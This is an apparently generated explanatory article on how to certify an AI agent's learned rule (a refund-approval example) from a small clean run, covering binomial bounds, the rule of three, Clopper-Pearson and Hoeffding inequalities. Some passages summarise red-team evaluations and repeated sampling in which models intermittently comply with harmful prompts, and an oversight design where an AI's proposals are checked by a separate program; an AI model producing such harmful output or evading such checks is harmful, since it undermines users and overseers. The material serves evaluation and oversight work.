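# Certifying a Learned Rule from a Small Sample Before an AI System Relies on It

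## What a certificate for a learned rule claims

Certifying a learned rule means deciding, from a limited number of checked cases, that an AI system may apply the rule without asking anyone. A learned rule is one the system has inferred from experience, and it specifies an action to take when a request meets a certain condition. The decision is statistical because nobody can check every case the rule will apply to. Engineers have long made similar decisions about other software, such as the programs that shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Many AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks by taking actions, now write their own rules, so the question arises for them too.

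Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, built such an agent for the customer service of a simulated bank. After each conversation, the agent learns a single bit, whether the bank's database ended up in the right state, and writes a "when this, then that" rule into a memory it can search in later conversations. With one of the language models they tried, learning from that bit alone raised the share of tasks solved to 1.6 times the baseline. But a rule that helps on average may still be wrong too often to run unattended, and designers set very different standards for when a rule may do so. In the research agents of Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, where a bad rule mostly wastes experiments, a stored lesson can become a standing rule if it contributed to at least one improvement.

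Other designs count how often a rule agrees with a person. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *PEAM*, describe a smartphone agent that learns when its user prefers Wi-Fi and when a particular SIM card. Every new rule starts out "silent", meaning that when its condition comes up, the phone suggests nothing and only records what the user chooses. Two agreements in a row activate the rule, and one disagreement sets the count back to zero. The phone still asks the user before an active rule changes the connection. Two agreements may well be enough for making a suggestion, but they would be poor grounds for switching networks unasked. In a test on real users' records, the generated rules chose correctly in 72.34% of executions. A rule with that accuracy would agree with the user in its first two cases about half the time (0.7234² ≈ 0.52). A rule can still qualify after a disagreement, but each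 disagreement lowers its confidence score, and the phone permanently discards a rule whose score falls below a set limit.

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, promote an agent one skill at a time. They divide the skill's outputs into windows of equal size and compute the correction rate, the share of outputs in a window that a human had to correct. To be promoted, a skill needs a correction rate that is at or below a threshold and lower than it was three windows earlier, as well as a human's recorded authorization. If a validated automatic scorer exists, the skill must also score well on it. Taken literally, the formula rules out promoting a skill that needed no corrections from the start, since its rate cannot fall below zero. A more serious problem is that the threshold applies to the observed rate regardless of window size, so ten outputs without a correction count as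 much as a thousand.

For coding agents, the usual measure is the approval rate. PagerDuty's *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) describes fifty groups of code changes, sorted by kind of work and by impact. For each group, the company tracks the share of agent-written changes that a human approved without asking for revisions. A group is meant to qualify for automatic approval once it has enough examples and the share stays above a threshold, though in July 2026 the system was not yet making such decisions. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, traces one such threshold, roughly 95% unmodified approvals, to Bala Priya C's *When Should a DevOps Agent Act Without Human Approval* (2026) and finds no measurement behind it. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a promotion rule of ten clean approvals as "chosen rather than derived".

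### The refund rule

A small online shop can illustrate the definitions needed to derive such a number. The shop's AI agent answers customers' messages, while the owner has so far decided every refund. The agent has inferred a rule from those decisions: approve refunds under $50 when the customer gives an order number. For now, the owner checks each refund the agent proposes. Ten new requests meet the rule's conditions, and the agent proposes to approve them all. The owner looks up each order and agrees all ten times. May the agent now pay such refunds without the owner's check?

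Each of the ten cases is a *trial*, a comparison of the rule's action with the correct action. A successful trial is a *confirmation*, and a series of trials with no recorded failure is a *clean run*. The rule can fail because the order number belongs to someone else, the shop has already refunded the order, or the return period has run out. It never refuses anything, so it cannot fail by wrongly turning a customer away.

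The *failure rate*, p, is the unknown probability that the rule's action is wrong in a case drawn from a stated population. The population might be all requests under $50 with an order number that the shop will receive over the next year. The *tolerance*, p0, is the highest failure rate at which the agent may rely on the rule. The owner has to set it by deciding what a wrong refund costs and how much checking is worth, because no statistical method can supply it. Suppose the owner accepts one wrong approval in a hundred, so p0 = 0.01. Since every refund is under $50, a rule within this tolerance loses less than 50 cents per request on average.

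That limits the failure rate per case, not the total number of failures, a distinction that *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* also draws. With 200 such refunds a month and a failure rate of exactly 1%, the owner should expect an average of two wrong approvals a month, and only about 13% of months would have none.

A *certificate* is a decision, made by a stated statistical test, that a rule's failure rate is below the tolerance. *False certification* means certifying a rule whose failure rate is above the tolerance. *Missed certification* means turning down a rule whose failure rate is below it, so the owner has to spend more hours checking. The *error level*, α, is the largest probability of false certification that the owner accepts, by convention 0.05. Controlling false certification alone is easy because, as Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, a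 study of AI systems that modify themselves, a test that rejects everything never makes a wrong acceptance. A useful test must also certify good rules with an amount of checking the owner can manage.

If a rule's true failure rate is anywhere above the tolerance, the test has at most a 5% chance of certifying it. This error level does not mean that a certified rule has a 95% chance of being good. If an agent only ever produced bad rules, every certificate would be false, and the error level would still hold. Even a specialist paper, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015), blurs this distinction when it describes 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its requirement. Calculating the chance that a certified rule is good also requires a prior, a view of how likely good rules were before the trials began.

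### Independent trials with one fixed failure rate

The arithmetic behind a certificate comes from a model called the Bernoulli process, which is like tossing the same biased coin repeatedly. Each toss has two possible outcomes, the probability of failure is the same every time, and no toss affects another. For the refund rule, this means each new request has the same probability p of a wrong approval, whatever happened with earlier requests.

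A learned rule can have a failure rate even though it approves every request that fits its condition, and each approval is either right or wrong. Ladkin and Littlewood explain why for software in general. If a program's output depends only on its input, then its output for each input is either correct or incorrect. The randomness comes from the inputs, which arrive according to some distribution, and the failure rate is the probability that the program gets an input drawn from that distribution wrong. Critics have called this model flawed when applied to software. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that their counterexamples violate the conditions for using it.

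The failure rate therefore depends on both the rule and the stream of requests. The same rule might fail once in 500 cases in a quiet bookshop and once in 20 at a seller of phone accessories with many dishonest customers. Also, not every agent's output is determined by its input alone. A language model used to check whether a message "gives an order number" may give different results for the same message. The model of trials still applies if the probability of error stays the same and one result does not influence the next. An agent that carries memories from one customer to another may not meet these conditions.

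Under the model, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The first failure comes at trial k with probability (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹p, and on average at trial 1/p. A rule that is wrong once in a hundred cases will therefore first fail, on average, at the hundredth trial, and ten trials will usually show no failure.

| True failure rate | Probability of ten successes in ten trials |
|---|---|
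| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 30% | 3% |

A rule that fails five times as often as the owner can accept would usually still produce ten confirmations in a row, so seeing no failures in ten cases does not show that the underlying failure rate is zero. The ten successes make a failure rate of 30% implausible, but at an error level of 0.05 they do not rule out rates up to about 26%. The same caution applies to records that include failures. Jarmak notes that nine approvals out of ten and ninety out of a hundred both come to 90%, but the smaller record gives a much less precise estimate of the underlying rate.

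### The certificate as an argument

A certificate rests on the argument that if the rule's failure rate were above the tolerance, the rule would pass the test with probability at most α. The rule passed, so either its failure rate is within the tolerance or something improbable has happened. The owner acts on the first possibility.

The arithmetic in the middle is safe, but it needs four premises about where the record came from:

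1. The tested cases represent the future ones.
2. The trials are independent.
3. The record shows every failure.
4. The owner fixed the rule and the stopping point before seeing the data.

Safety engineers arrived at much the same list. IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems, covers the case where a system passes a series of tests without a failure. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, list the five assumptions the standard states for systems that rarely have to act, and explain how a reactor's protection system can meet them. Three of the five correspond directly to premises above.

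| Premise | Assumption in IEC 61508 | Reactor protection system | Refund rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested cases represent future ones | Test data have the same distribution as demands in operation | Testers simulate each kind of incident in proportion to its frequency | The ten requests came in one ordinary week; a holiday sale may bring others |
| Trials are independent | Test runs are independent with respect to the cause of a failure | The system returns to the same initial state after each shutdown | Three of the ten requests may come from one customer or one faulty batch |
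| The record shows every failure | An adequate mechanism detects any failure | Every simulated incident should shut the reactor down, so testers know the right answer | A wrong approval may come to light weeks later, or never |

The remaining two assumptions are that there are more than 100 tests and that none fails. The owner's ten trials don't meet the first. By comparison, the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed failure rate of one in a thousand.

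The fourth premise is not listed separately, but it is part of the practice that Bishop and Povyakalo describe. If a test fails, engineers correct the software and restart testing without counting the earlier successes. An owner breaks this premise by rewriting the refund rule after a bad case and still counting the nine good ones, or by checking cases until the record happens to look good. The cases from which the agent inferred the rule cannot count as trials either, because the agent shaped the rule to fit them and their agreement was close to guaranteed. PEAM handles this well because it derives a rule from old records, and only the user's later choices can activate it. Those choices are also better evidence than approvals, because the user makes them without seeing a suggestion. An approval may mean only that the reviewer had stopped looking, and Weber and Taneja give the same warning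 about low correction rates.

Ladkin and Littlewood consider a client with logs of about 100 million operating hours without a failure, far more than the calculation requires for the safety level the client wants. They still expect the claim to fail in general, because the client has not shown that the formula's premises hold. In one of their examples, a program has a maintenance mode in which it no longer performs its critical function. The mode was never used in the operating history. In the new installation, the inputs match the old ones except that an occasional input happens to be the exact combination that switches the mode on, and the program fails. More hours of the old history would not have helped. Similarly, ten confirmations of a learned rule are weak evidence partly because there are so few, and a thousand would fix only that problem.

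### A frozen rule

The certificate applies to one fixed object. Wu and colleagues make this explicit for AI systems that improve themselves. They start from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is useful, and replace the proof with a statistical test. They distinguish testing a frozen checkpoint, which is a trained model whose parameters no longer change, from testing the training procedure that produced it. Testing the checkpoint requires scoring it on freshly drawn examples, while testing the procedure requires running the training afresh many times and scoring the results. Success with one checkpoint does not certify the procedure, which might produce a worse one next time.

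As with the checkpoint, even a few hundred clean trials of the refund rule would not certify the next rule the agent infers, such as one about exchanges or late deliveries. To certify the agent as a learner of rules, the owner would have to treat each learned rule as a single trial and measure what share of them are good, which would take a much larger experiment. A small edit also makes a different rule. If "under $50" becomes "under $60", nobody has checked the requests between the two amounts.

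Freezing a rule is hard in a system built to keep learning. In the memory system that Tablan and colleagues use, automatic processes merge duplicate entries, reconcile conflicting ones and derive new ones from clusters of old ones, with no human curation in their experiments. These changes may well improve the memory, but a count of confirmations applies only to the wording that was tested, and after a merge it is unclear which rule the ten successes support. The system around the rule can also change while the wording stays the same. Jarmak argues that a track record describes one configuration of language model, prompts and supporting software, and that changing any of these reopens the question of whether the record still applies. For the shop, this means storing the rule's exact text and the agent's version with the count, and starting a new count when either changes in a way that could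 alter what the agent approves.

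## No failures seen: the exact binomial bound and the rule of three

After ten confirmations, the refund rule has an observed failure rate of zero. The owner can calculate how high the true failure rate could be and still leave a reasonable chance of ten successes in a row.

The probability of a clean run of n trials, (1 − p)ⁿ, gets smaller as the rule gets worse, and at some failure rate it falls to the error level α. To find that rate, set

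(1 − p)ⁿ = α

and solve for p:

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

For ten trials and α = 0.05, the tenth root of 0.05 is 0.741, so p = 1 − 0.741 = 0.259. A rule that fails in 25.9% of cases has a 5% chance of a clean run of ten, and any worse rule has a smaller chance. The 25.9% figure is the *exact binomial bound* for this clean run. The owner may certify the rule if the bound is no higher than the tolerance, and 25.9% is far above a tolerance of 1%. Shorter runs give higher bounds. Two agreements, enough to activate a rule on the phone agent of Wan and colleagues, give a bound of 78%.

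### The rule of three

We can approximate the bound without taking a root. Taking logarithms of both sides of the first equation gives n ln(1 − p) = ln α. When α is 0.05, the right-hand side is −2.996, or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and the bound is roughly 3/n.

Both approximations raise the bound, because ln 20 is slightly less than 3 and −ln(1 − p) is always slightly more than p. The shortcut 3/n is therefore always more cautious than the exact bound, noticeably so for short runs.

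| Clean run | Rule of three | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63.2% |
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |

The rule is usually credited to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). But *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, dates the first discussion of the idea in the medical literature to 1975.

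Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell one of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples. A contrast agent that radiologists have used for years causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had the reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, on the new agent's risk, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. A group of 167 patients given the old agent would also have no reactions about 78% of the time. It would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction to show that the new agent was safer.

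Surgeons have drawn the same hasty conclusion from their own records. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) collected published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. Eypasch therefore considered it premature or even irresponsible to call such an operation the method of choice based on a single series. Eypasch recommends 3/n only for more than 30 cases, which is sensible because the exact value for fewer is easy to get with a calculator.

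### How long a clean run has to be

The owner has a tolerance and wants to know how many trials to plan for, so the formula has to run the other way:

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p0)

At an error level of 0.05, a tolerance of 10% requires 29 trials with no failures. A tolerance of 5% requires 59, one of 1% requires 299, and one of 0.1% requires 2,995. Each tenfold cut in the tolerance requires about ten times as many trials. At 200 eligible requests a month, the shop's owner would have to keep checking every refund for about six weeks to reach the 299 needed for a 1% tolerance, and all 299 would have to be right.

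Ten clean approvals fall far short of this. If the owner certified the rule after ten, a rule that was wrong slightly more than once in a hundred cases would pass about 90% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* applies the formula to coding agents, with suggested tolerances of 10% for writing documentation, 5% for running ordinary shell commands and 2% for changing business logic. The 2% tolerance requires 149 clean runs, compared with the customary ten. Some actions, including destructive commands and access to secrets, get a tolerance of zero. The formula has no finite answer for those, because no number of clean runs can show that a failure is impossible.

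Safety engineers use the same arithmetic. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from IEC 61508 that gives the failure-free history a system needs at each of four safety levels. For 95% confidence, the required number of demands is 3 divided by the lowest failure rate in the level's range. For 99%, it is 4.6 divided by that rate, since ln 100 is about 4.6. At the highest level, a system that rarely has to act needs 300,000 failure-free demands for 95% confidence.

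Daniels and Tudor reproduce the table to attack it. They describe a program with a counter that goes up by one at each execution and cannot exceed 65,535. The program gives 65,535 correct outputs, then a wrong one when the counter wraps round to zero. After those 65,535 correct outputs, the formula gives a bound of about one failure in 22,000 executions, even though the next execution is certain to fail. Ladkin answers such counterexamples by pointing out that the model requires the failure probability to stay the same between trials, and here it changes. A refund agent could have a similar hidden fault, for instance if its memory of past conversations fills up and it loses track of which orders it has already refunded.

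### Records with failures

A plan that requires zero failures can reject a good rule. Suppose the refund rule is wrong only once in a thousand cases, a tenth of the error rate the owner allows. It still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials, in which case the owner would reject it. A test that a rule can pass despite a failure would be useful.

Clopper and Pearson supplied one in 1934. For a clean run, the bound is the failure rate at which a result of zero failures has probability α. For a record with k failures in n trials, it is the failure rate at which k *or fewer* failures have probability α. Written out, the bound is the value of p that solves

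Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = α, summing over j from 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n trials fail. Statisticians call this inverting the binomial tail. With k = 0 only one term remains, (1 − p)ⁿ, and the clean-run formula comes back. With failures in the record there is usually no neat solution, but a computer finds it at once as the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

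If the tolerance is a 10% failure rate, 29 trials with no failures are enough. With one failure, the owner needs 46 trials, because at a 10% failure rate the chance of at most one failure in 46 trials is just under 5% (0.8% for none plus 4.0% for exactly one). With 45 trials, that chance would be 5.2%.

| Tolerance | Trials needed with no failure | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
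| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

If the owner plans for 473 trials and allows one failure, a rule that is wrong once in a thousand cases passes about 92% of the time, up from 74% under the plan that allows no failures and takes 174 fewer trials. The owner has to choose the plan before testing starts. Someone who plans for 29 trials, sees one failure and then extends the test to 46 gives the rule two chances to pass, and a rule with a 10% failure rate passes 7.2% of the time.

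In Jarmak's comparison of two records with 90% approval, the bound on the failure rate is 39% for one failure in ten trials and about 16% for ten failures in a hundred.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson bound to decide whether to accept a control policy, such as one that adjusts the power of a mobile network, when the vendor delivers it as a sealed program. Each trial is a complete simulator run from a freshly drawn starting state, which keeps the trials independent. A run counts as a failure if the policy misses its goal or breaks a safety limit, so a policy cannot look safe by stopping at once. The buyer accepts the policy only if the bound is at or below the highest acceptable failure rate. The paper distinguishes that rate from the confidence level, which is easily confused with it. In the refund example, going from 95% to 99% confidence would leave the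 owner's tolerance at 1% but raise the number of failure-free trials needed from 299 to 459.

They reject the interval that most introductory courses teach, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error. With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 0%, which would imply that the rule is perfect after only ten clean approvals.

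### What "exact" guarantees

"Exact" means that the calculation uses the binomial distribution itself, with no approximation. As a result, the coverage, which is the share of samples in which the bound is at or above the true failure rate, is at least 95% and often well above that. With ten trials, for example, the lowest bound the method can give is 25.9%, so the coverage is 100% for any rule with a true failure rate below that.

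Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless the user insists on guaranteed coverage. They recommend intervals, including the Wilson interval, whose coverage is close to 95% on average but can fall below it. A certificate needs guaranteed coverage because it states a maximum chance of error, though their advice is good for estimating a proportion. After ten trials with no failures, the one-sided Wilson upper bound on the failure rate is 21.3%. A rule that fails at that rate has a 9% chance of passing all ten trials, nearly twice the 5% error level the owner agreed to.

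When a run has no failures, the exact bound cannot be tightened. If some method gave a bound below 25.9% after ten successes in ten trials, rules with failure rates between that bound and 25.9% would produce such a run more than 5% of the time, so the method's 95% guarantee would fail for those rules. The test is still slightly stricter than necessary because the number of trials must be whole. At a tolerance of 10%, 28 trials would give an error level of 5.2%, so the test uses 29, which gives 4.7%.

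It is easy to use the wrong limit, because Brown and colleagues describe a two-sided interval and much statistical software reports one. A two-sided interval splits the 5% between a lower and an upper limit, and for ten trials with no failures its upper limit is 30.8%. The owner cares only whether the failure rate is too high, so the whole 5% belongs on the upper side.

### What the 95% refers to

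If a thousand shops each had a rule that fails in 26% of cases, and each owner checked ten requests, about 49 owners would see no failures and compute an upper bound of 25.9%, which is slightly too low. The other 951 would see at least one failure and get a bound of 39% or more. The 95% describes how often the method gives a bound that is not too low across all these shops. An owner who sees ten successes cannot tell from the arithmetic alone whether their own bound is too low.

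The 25.9% bound is the highest failure rate that the data leave open, and the true rate may be far lower. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* warns against reading the bound as the probability that the eleventh refund will be wrong. That probability is 1 in 12, or 8.3%, if every failure rate was equally plausible before the trials. The drug-safety review describes regulatory guidance that uses such a bound as an estimate. When a side effect first appears after a drug's trials are over, the guidance uses the rule of three to assign it a frequency, which can make a very rare effect look more common than it is.

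Treating an upper limit as the actual rate can understate a risk, as Winkler and colleagues show. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/13,000 for the test's false-positive rate. Using that limit as the rate gives a 1.8% chance that the baby had the disorder. Using a lower estimate, which also drew on what experts knew about the test, gives a 5.3% chance. Overstating the false-positive rate made a real illness look about a third as likely. The owner should therefore use the bound to decide whether to certify the rule, but use a different estimate to predict the cost of wrong refunds.

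### How far a clean result should move belief

A certificate is a yes or a no, but someone who already has a view about the rule may prefer to know how much a run with no failures should change that view. Kaur (2026) answers this question in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to get an AI model to produce harmful output.

The calculation compares two hypotheses, a high failure rate pᵤ and an acceptable one pₛ. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean run is its probability under the first divided by its probability under the second:

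[(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

The new odds of the high rate are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 makes the high rate very unlikely.

A result with no failures is informative only to the extent that failures would otherwise have been likely. Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. If a model gives harmful answers to either 0.1% or 0.05% of such prompts, and all 520 answers are harmless, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.77. This moves even odds to a 44% chance of the higher rate. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same result gives a ratio of 0.073 and cuts the chance of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. In the units Kaur uses, the result provides 0.375 bits of evidence in the first case and 3.78 in the second.

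By this measure, the refund rule's ten confirmations are weak evidence on the question the owner cares about. They give a ratio of 0.95 between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. They are stronger evidence that the rule isn't very bad, with a ratio of 0.12 between 20% and 1%. Even the 299 clean trials needed for a certificate at 1% give a ratio of only 0.22 between 1% and 0.5%. Kaur's table lists 458 clean trials for a tenfold shift in the odds between those two rates and 915 for a hundredfold shift.

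Kaur uses *evidential ceiling* to mean the most that any one result can shift belief on a given budget. Suppose a tester can run at most 100,000 trials, and a clean result counts as informative if it at least halves the odds of a failure rate relative to a rate half as large. Then no clean run within that limit is informative for failure rates below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is that rare, only that a larger set of prompts would not help if it were. The conclusion depends on the budget and on the factor of two, and a larger budget would make clean runs informative at somewhat lower rates.

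It also applies only to tests in which failures occur at their natural rate. Kaur considers a skilled red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, it provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is safe, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1% example. The shop could similarly send the agent requests that use other customers' order numbers, which a careless rule would nearly always approve. Such tests would quickly expose a particular fault, but they cannot replace the 299 ordinary cases because they don't measure how often real customers trigger it.

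### When three clean samples hide failures

Language models can fail on a request they handled correctly a moment earlier. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on about 225 prompts from a safety benchmark. In the first round, each model answered each prompt three times at temperature zero, the setting that adds the least randomness to its choice of words. For 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs, none of the three answers failed.

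Three clean samples give a bound of 63%, so those pairs could still have failed often. Broadwater then ran the same prompts on the same models 100 times each at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Many prompts that had looked safe occasionally failed, even at temperature zero, and on some of them a model switched between refusing and complying. Models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two in how often they failed. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate stabilized only after about 20 to 50 samples.

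Broadwater's conclusion that shallow testing systematically underestimates risk is slightly too strong if the samples are independent, as the study assumes. A prompt that fails 10% of the time will show no failures in three samples 73% of the time and look safe. In the other 27% of cases, it will show a failure rate of at least a third and look much worse than it is. These errors cancel when averaged over many prompts. The danger is in trusting a result with no failures for a single prompt, as an owner does when certifying one rule after a handful of confirmations.

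Deep sampling of one request provides almost no evidence about other requests. If the owner ran one refund request through the agent 100 times and got 100 correct approvals, the bound of 2.95% would apply only to that request.

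## Hoeffding's inequality, and trials that are not independent

The exact binomial bound applies to trials that succeed or fail independently, each with the same probability of success. Many records don't fit that description. A refund can be partly right, and requests from the same customer tend to go right or wrong together. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, is the best-known bound that needs fewer assumptions.

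Suppose each trial gets a score between 0 and 1, with 1 for a fully correct action. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, state the inequality in the one-sided form that a certificate needs. With probability at least 1 − α,

true mean score ≥ observed mean score − √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

The margin on the right depends only on the number of trials and the error level. If a correct refund scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the true mean score is 1 − p, and a clean run gives an upper bound on the failure rate of √(ln(1/α) / 2n). For the owner's ten confirmations that is 38.7%, compared with 25.9% from the exact bound. The length of clean run needed for a tolerance p0 is

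n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2p0²)

| Tolerance | Exact bound | Hoeffding | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 150 | 5 |
| 5% | 59 | 600 | 10 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,979 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,497,867 | 500 |

At 200 eligible requests a month, the shop would need more than six years of perfect results, instead of six weeks, to certify the rule at 1%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives an even higher figure, 18,445 sessions for an accuracy of one percentage point, because it uses the two-sided version of the inequality, which has 2/α in place of 1/α.

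### Where the extra trials go

A pass-or-fail score with failure rate p has variance p(1 − p). The variance is largest, at 0.25, when p is 50%, and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. At a failure rate of 1% it is only 0.0099. When results vary so little, fewer trials should be enough to estimate the rate precisely, but Hoeffding's margin does not depend on the variance.

The proof shows exactly where the waste comes in. Let F be the number of failures in n trials and s any positive number. The quantity e^(−sF) equals 1 when the run is clean and is positive otherwise, so the probability of a clean run cannot be larger than its average value. For independent trials that average is

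(1 − p + pe^(−s))ⁿ

We may choose the s that makes this smallest. As s grows, e^(−s) approaches 0 and the expression falls to (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the exact probability of a clean run, so the method has not loosened the bound so far.

Hoeffding's simplification replaces the bracket with e^(−sp + s²/8), which is larger but easier to handle. The 8 comes from assuming the largest possible variance, 0.25. The best s is now 4p, and the bound on the probability of a clean run becomes e^(−2np²). At a failure rate of 1%, each extra success makes a clean run 1% less likely, but lowers the simplified bound by only 0.02%. The bound shrinks 50 times more slowly than the true probability, which is why the required number of trials grows as 1/p0² instead of 1/p0.

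Without the simplification, the same method also covers records with failures. If q is the observed failure rate, the probability of a rate that low or lower is at most e^(−nD), where

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

for any p above q. Statisticians call D the relative entropy and the result a Chernoff bound. With q = 0, D is −ln(1 − p), and the exact clean-run formula comes back. For ten failures in a hundred trials, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is about 16%, the Chernoff bound gives 18.9% and Hoeffding's formula gives 22.2%. Hoeffding's paper already contained the sharper version, as Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) point out in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. The simple formula became famous because anyone can solve it by hand. It costs little when failure rates are near 50%, but a certificate is normally about rates near zero.

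Researchers still use Hoeffding's inequality to certify results about agents. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, compare ways for an agent to recover from a failure midway through a task. Their rule certifies one recovery action as the best only if its observed score beats every other by more than twice a Hoeffding margin. When the best action was truly ahead by 40 percentage points, the rule certified it 97.9% of the time with 128 runs per action. When the true lead was 6 points, the rule certified it less than 0.1% of the time, even with 512 runs per action. With that many runs, the observed lead would have to exceed 13 points even if there were only two actions and the error level were 0.05.

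### Bounds that adapt to the variance

If the owner knew the variance of the scores, an older result called Bennett's inequality would give a margin that shrinks with it. The owner doesn't know it, because the variance depends on the unknown failure rate. Maurer and Pontil therefore use the sample variance V, computed from the scores themselves. Their *empirical Bernstein bound* has the margin

√(2V ln(2/α) / n) + 7 ln(2/α) / (3(n − 1))

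In a clean run every score is the same, so V is zero and only the last term remains, roughly 8.6/n. The owner would need 862 clean trials for a tolerance of 1%, which is far fewer than the 14,979 required by Hoeffding's inequality but almost three times the exact number. For runs shorter than 52 trials, the bound is worse than Hoeffding's. The bound is more useful for graded scores that cluster tightly around a value other than 0 or 1.

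Waudby-Smith and Ramdas get tighter bounds by treating the test as a series of bets. To test whether the true mean could be some value m, a statistician starts with an imaginary dollar and bets on each score before seeing it, at odds that would be fair if m were the true mean. Nobody can expect to make money at fair odds, so if the dollar grows to 1/α dollars ($20 at the usual error level of α = 0.05), the statistician rejects m.

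For the refund rule, the owner can bet against a failure rate of 1%. At fair odds, staking all the money on success multiplies it by 1/0.99 after each success. The total passes $20 at the 299th success in a row, which is also when the binomial test would certify the rule, but a single failure would leave nothing. Staking only half the money each time requires 595 successes in a row, but a failure then loses only half the money. Good betting strategies adjust the stake using the scores seen so far, which lets the bounds adapt to the variance without estimating it separately.

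### Graded scores and changing rates

People usually defend Hoeffding's inequality by saying that it covers cases the binomial calculation does not. It allows graded scores, so the owner could record the dollars lost on each request, from 0 to 50, instead of marking it right or wrong. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general formula, in which each trial may have its own lowest and highest value. Trials can also have different failure rates, as long as they are independent. For example, a request about a lost parcel may be riskier than one about a late delivery.

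Another version, often called the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, lets each rate depend on what happened before. It applies to the running total of the differences between each result and its expected value given the past. This total is a *martingale*, a process whose next change averages zero whatever has happened so far. The inequality covers an agent that becomes more careful after a mistake, or a customer who tries again after one false claim succeeds.

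If no trial fails, however, the owner does not need Hoeffding's looser bound. With independent trials at different rates, the probability of no failures is the product of the separate success probabilities, which is never larger than (1 − p̄)ⁿ, where p̄ is the average failure rate. So 299 trials without a failure still support an average below 1%. The same number works for graded losses, because a loss that averages at least 1% of the maximum must be above zero at least 1% of the time. If the maximum loss is $50, 299 requests with no loss limit the average to 50 cents per request, while Hoeffding's formula gives $3.54. A similar argument works when failure rates depend on the past. In that case, once the record contains failures, the exact binomial test loses its guarantee, but the Chernoff bound keeps it.

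When the rate varies, there is no single p to bound, so the certificate limits the average rate over the trials that took place. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) describes a design in which an AI system proposes changes to the requirements that a monitoring program checks, such as how soon a hospital alarm must lead to a recorded intervention. A separate program, which the AI cannot influence, tests each proposal on cases that arise after the proposal was chosen. The test uses a Hoeffding bound that holds without assuming independence or a stable rate, but it needs far more trials than an exact test would need under repeated inspection. Lanotte states that the bound concerns only the cases in the sample, since two possible futures can share the same record up to the decision and differ in every case after it.

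Suppose the refund rule's failure rate rises steadily from 0% to 1.8% during six weeks of checking, as word spreads that the shop pays easily. The average is 0.9%, so a certificate that the average is below 1% would be correct. But when the agent begins working alone, the rule would be failing at almost twice the rate the owner accepts. An average may also hide a kind of request on which the rule always fails.

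### Twenty confirmations from one customer

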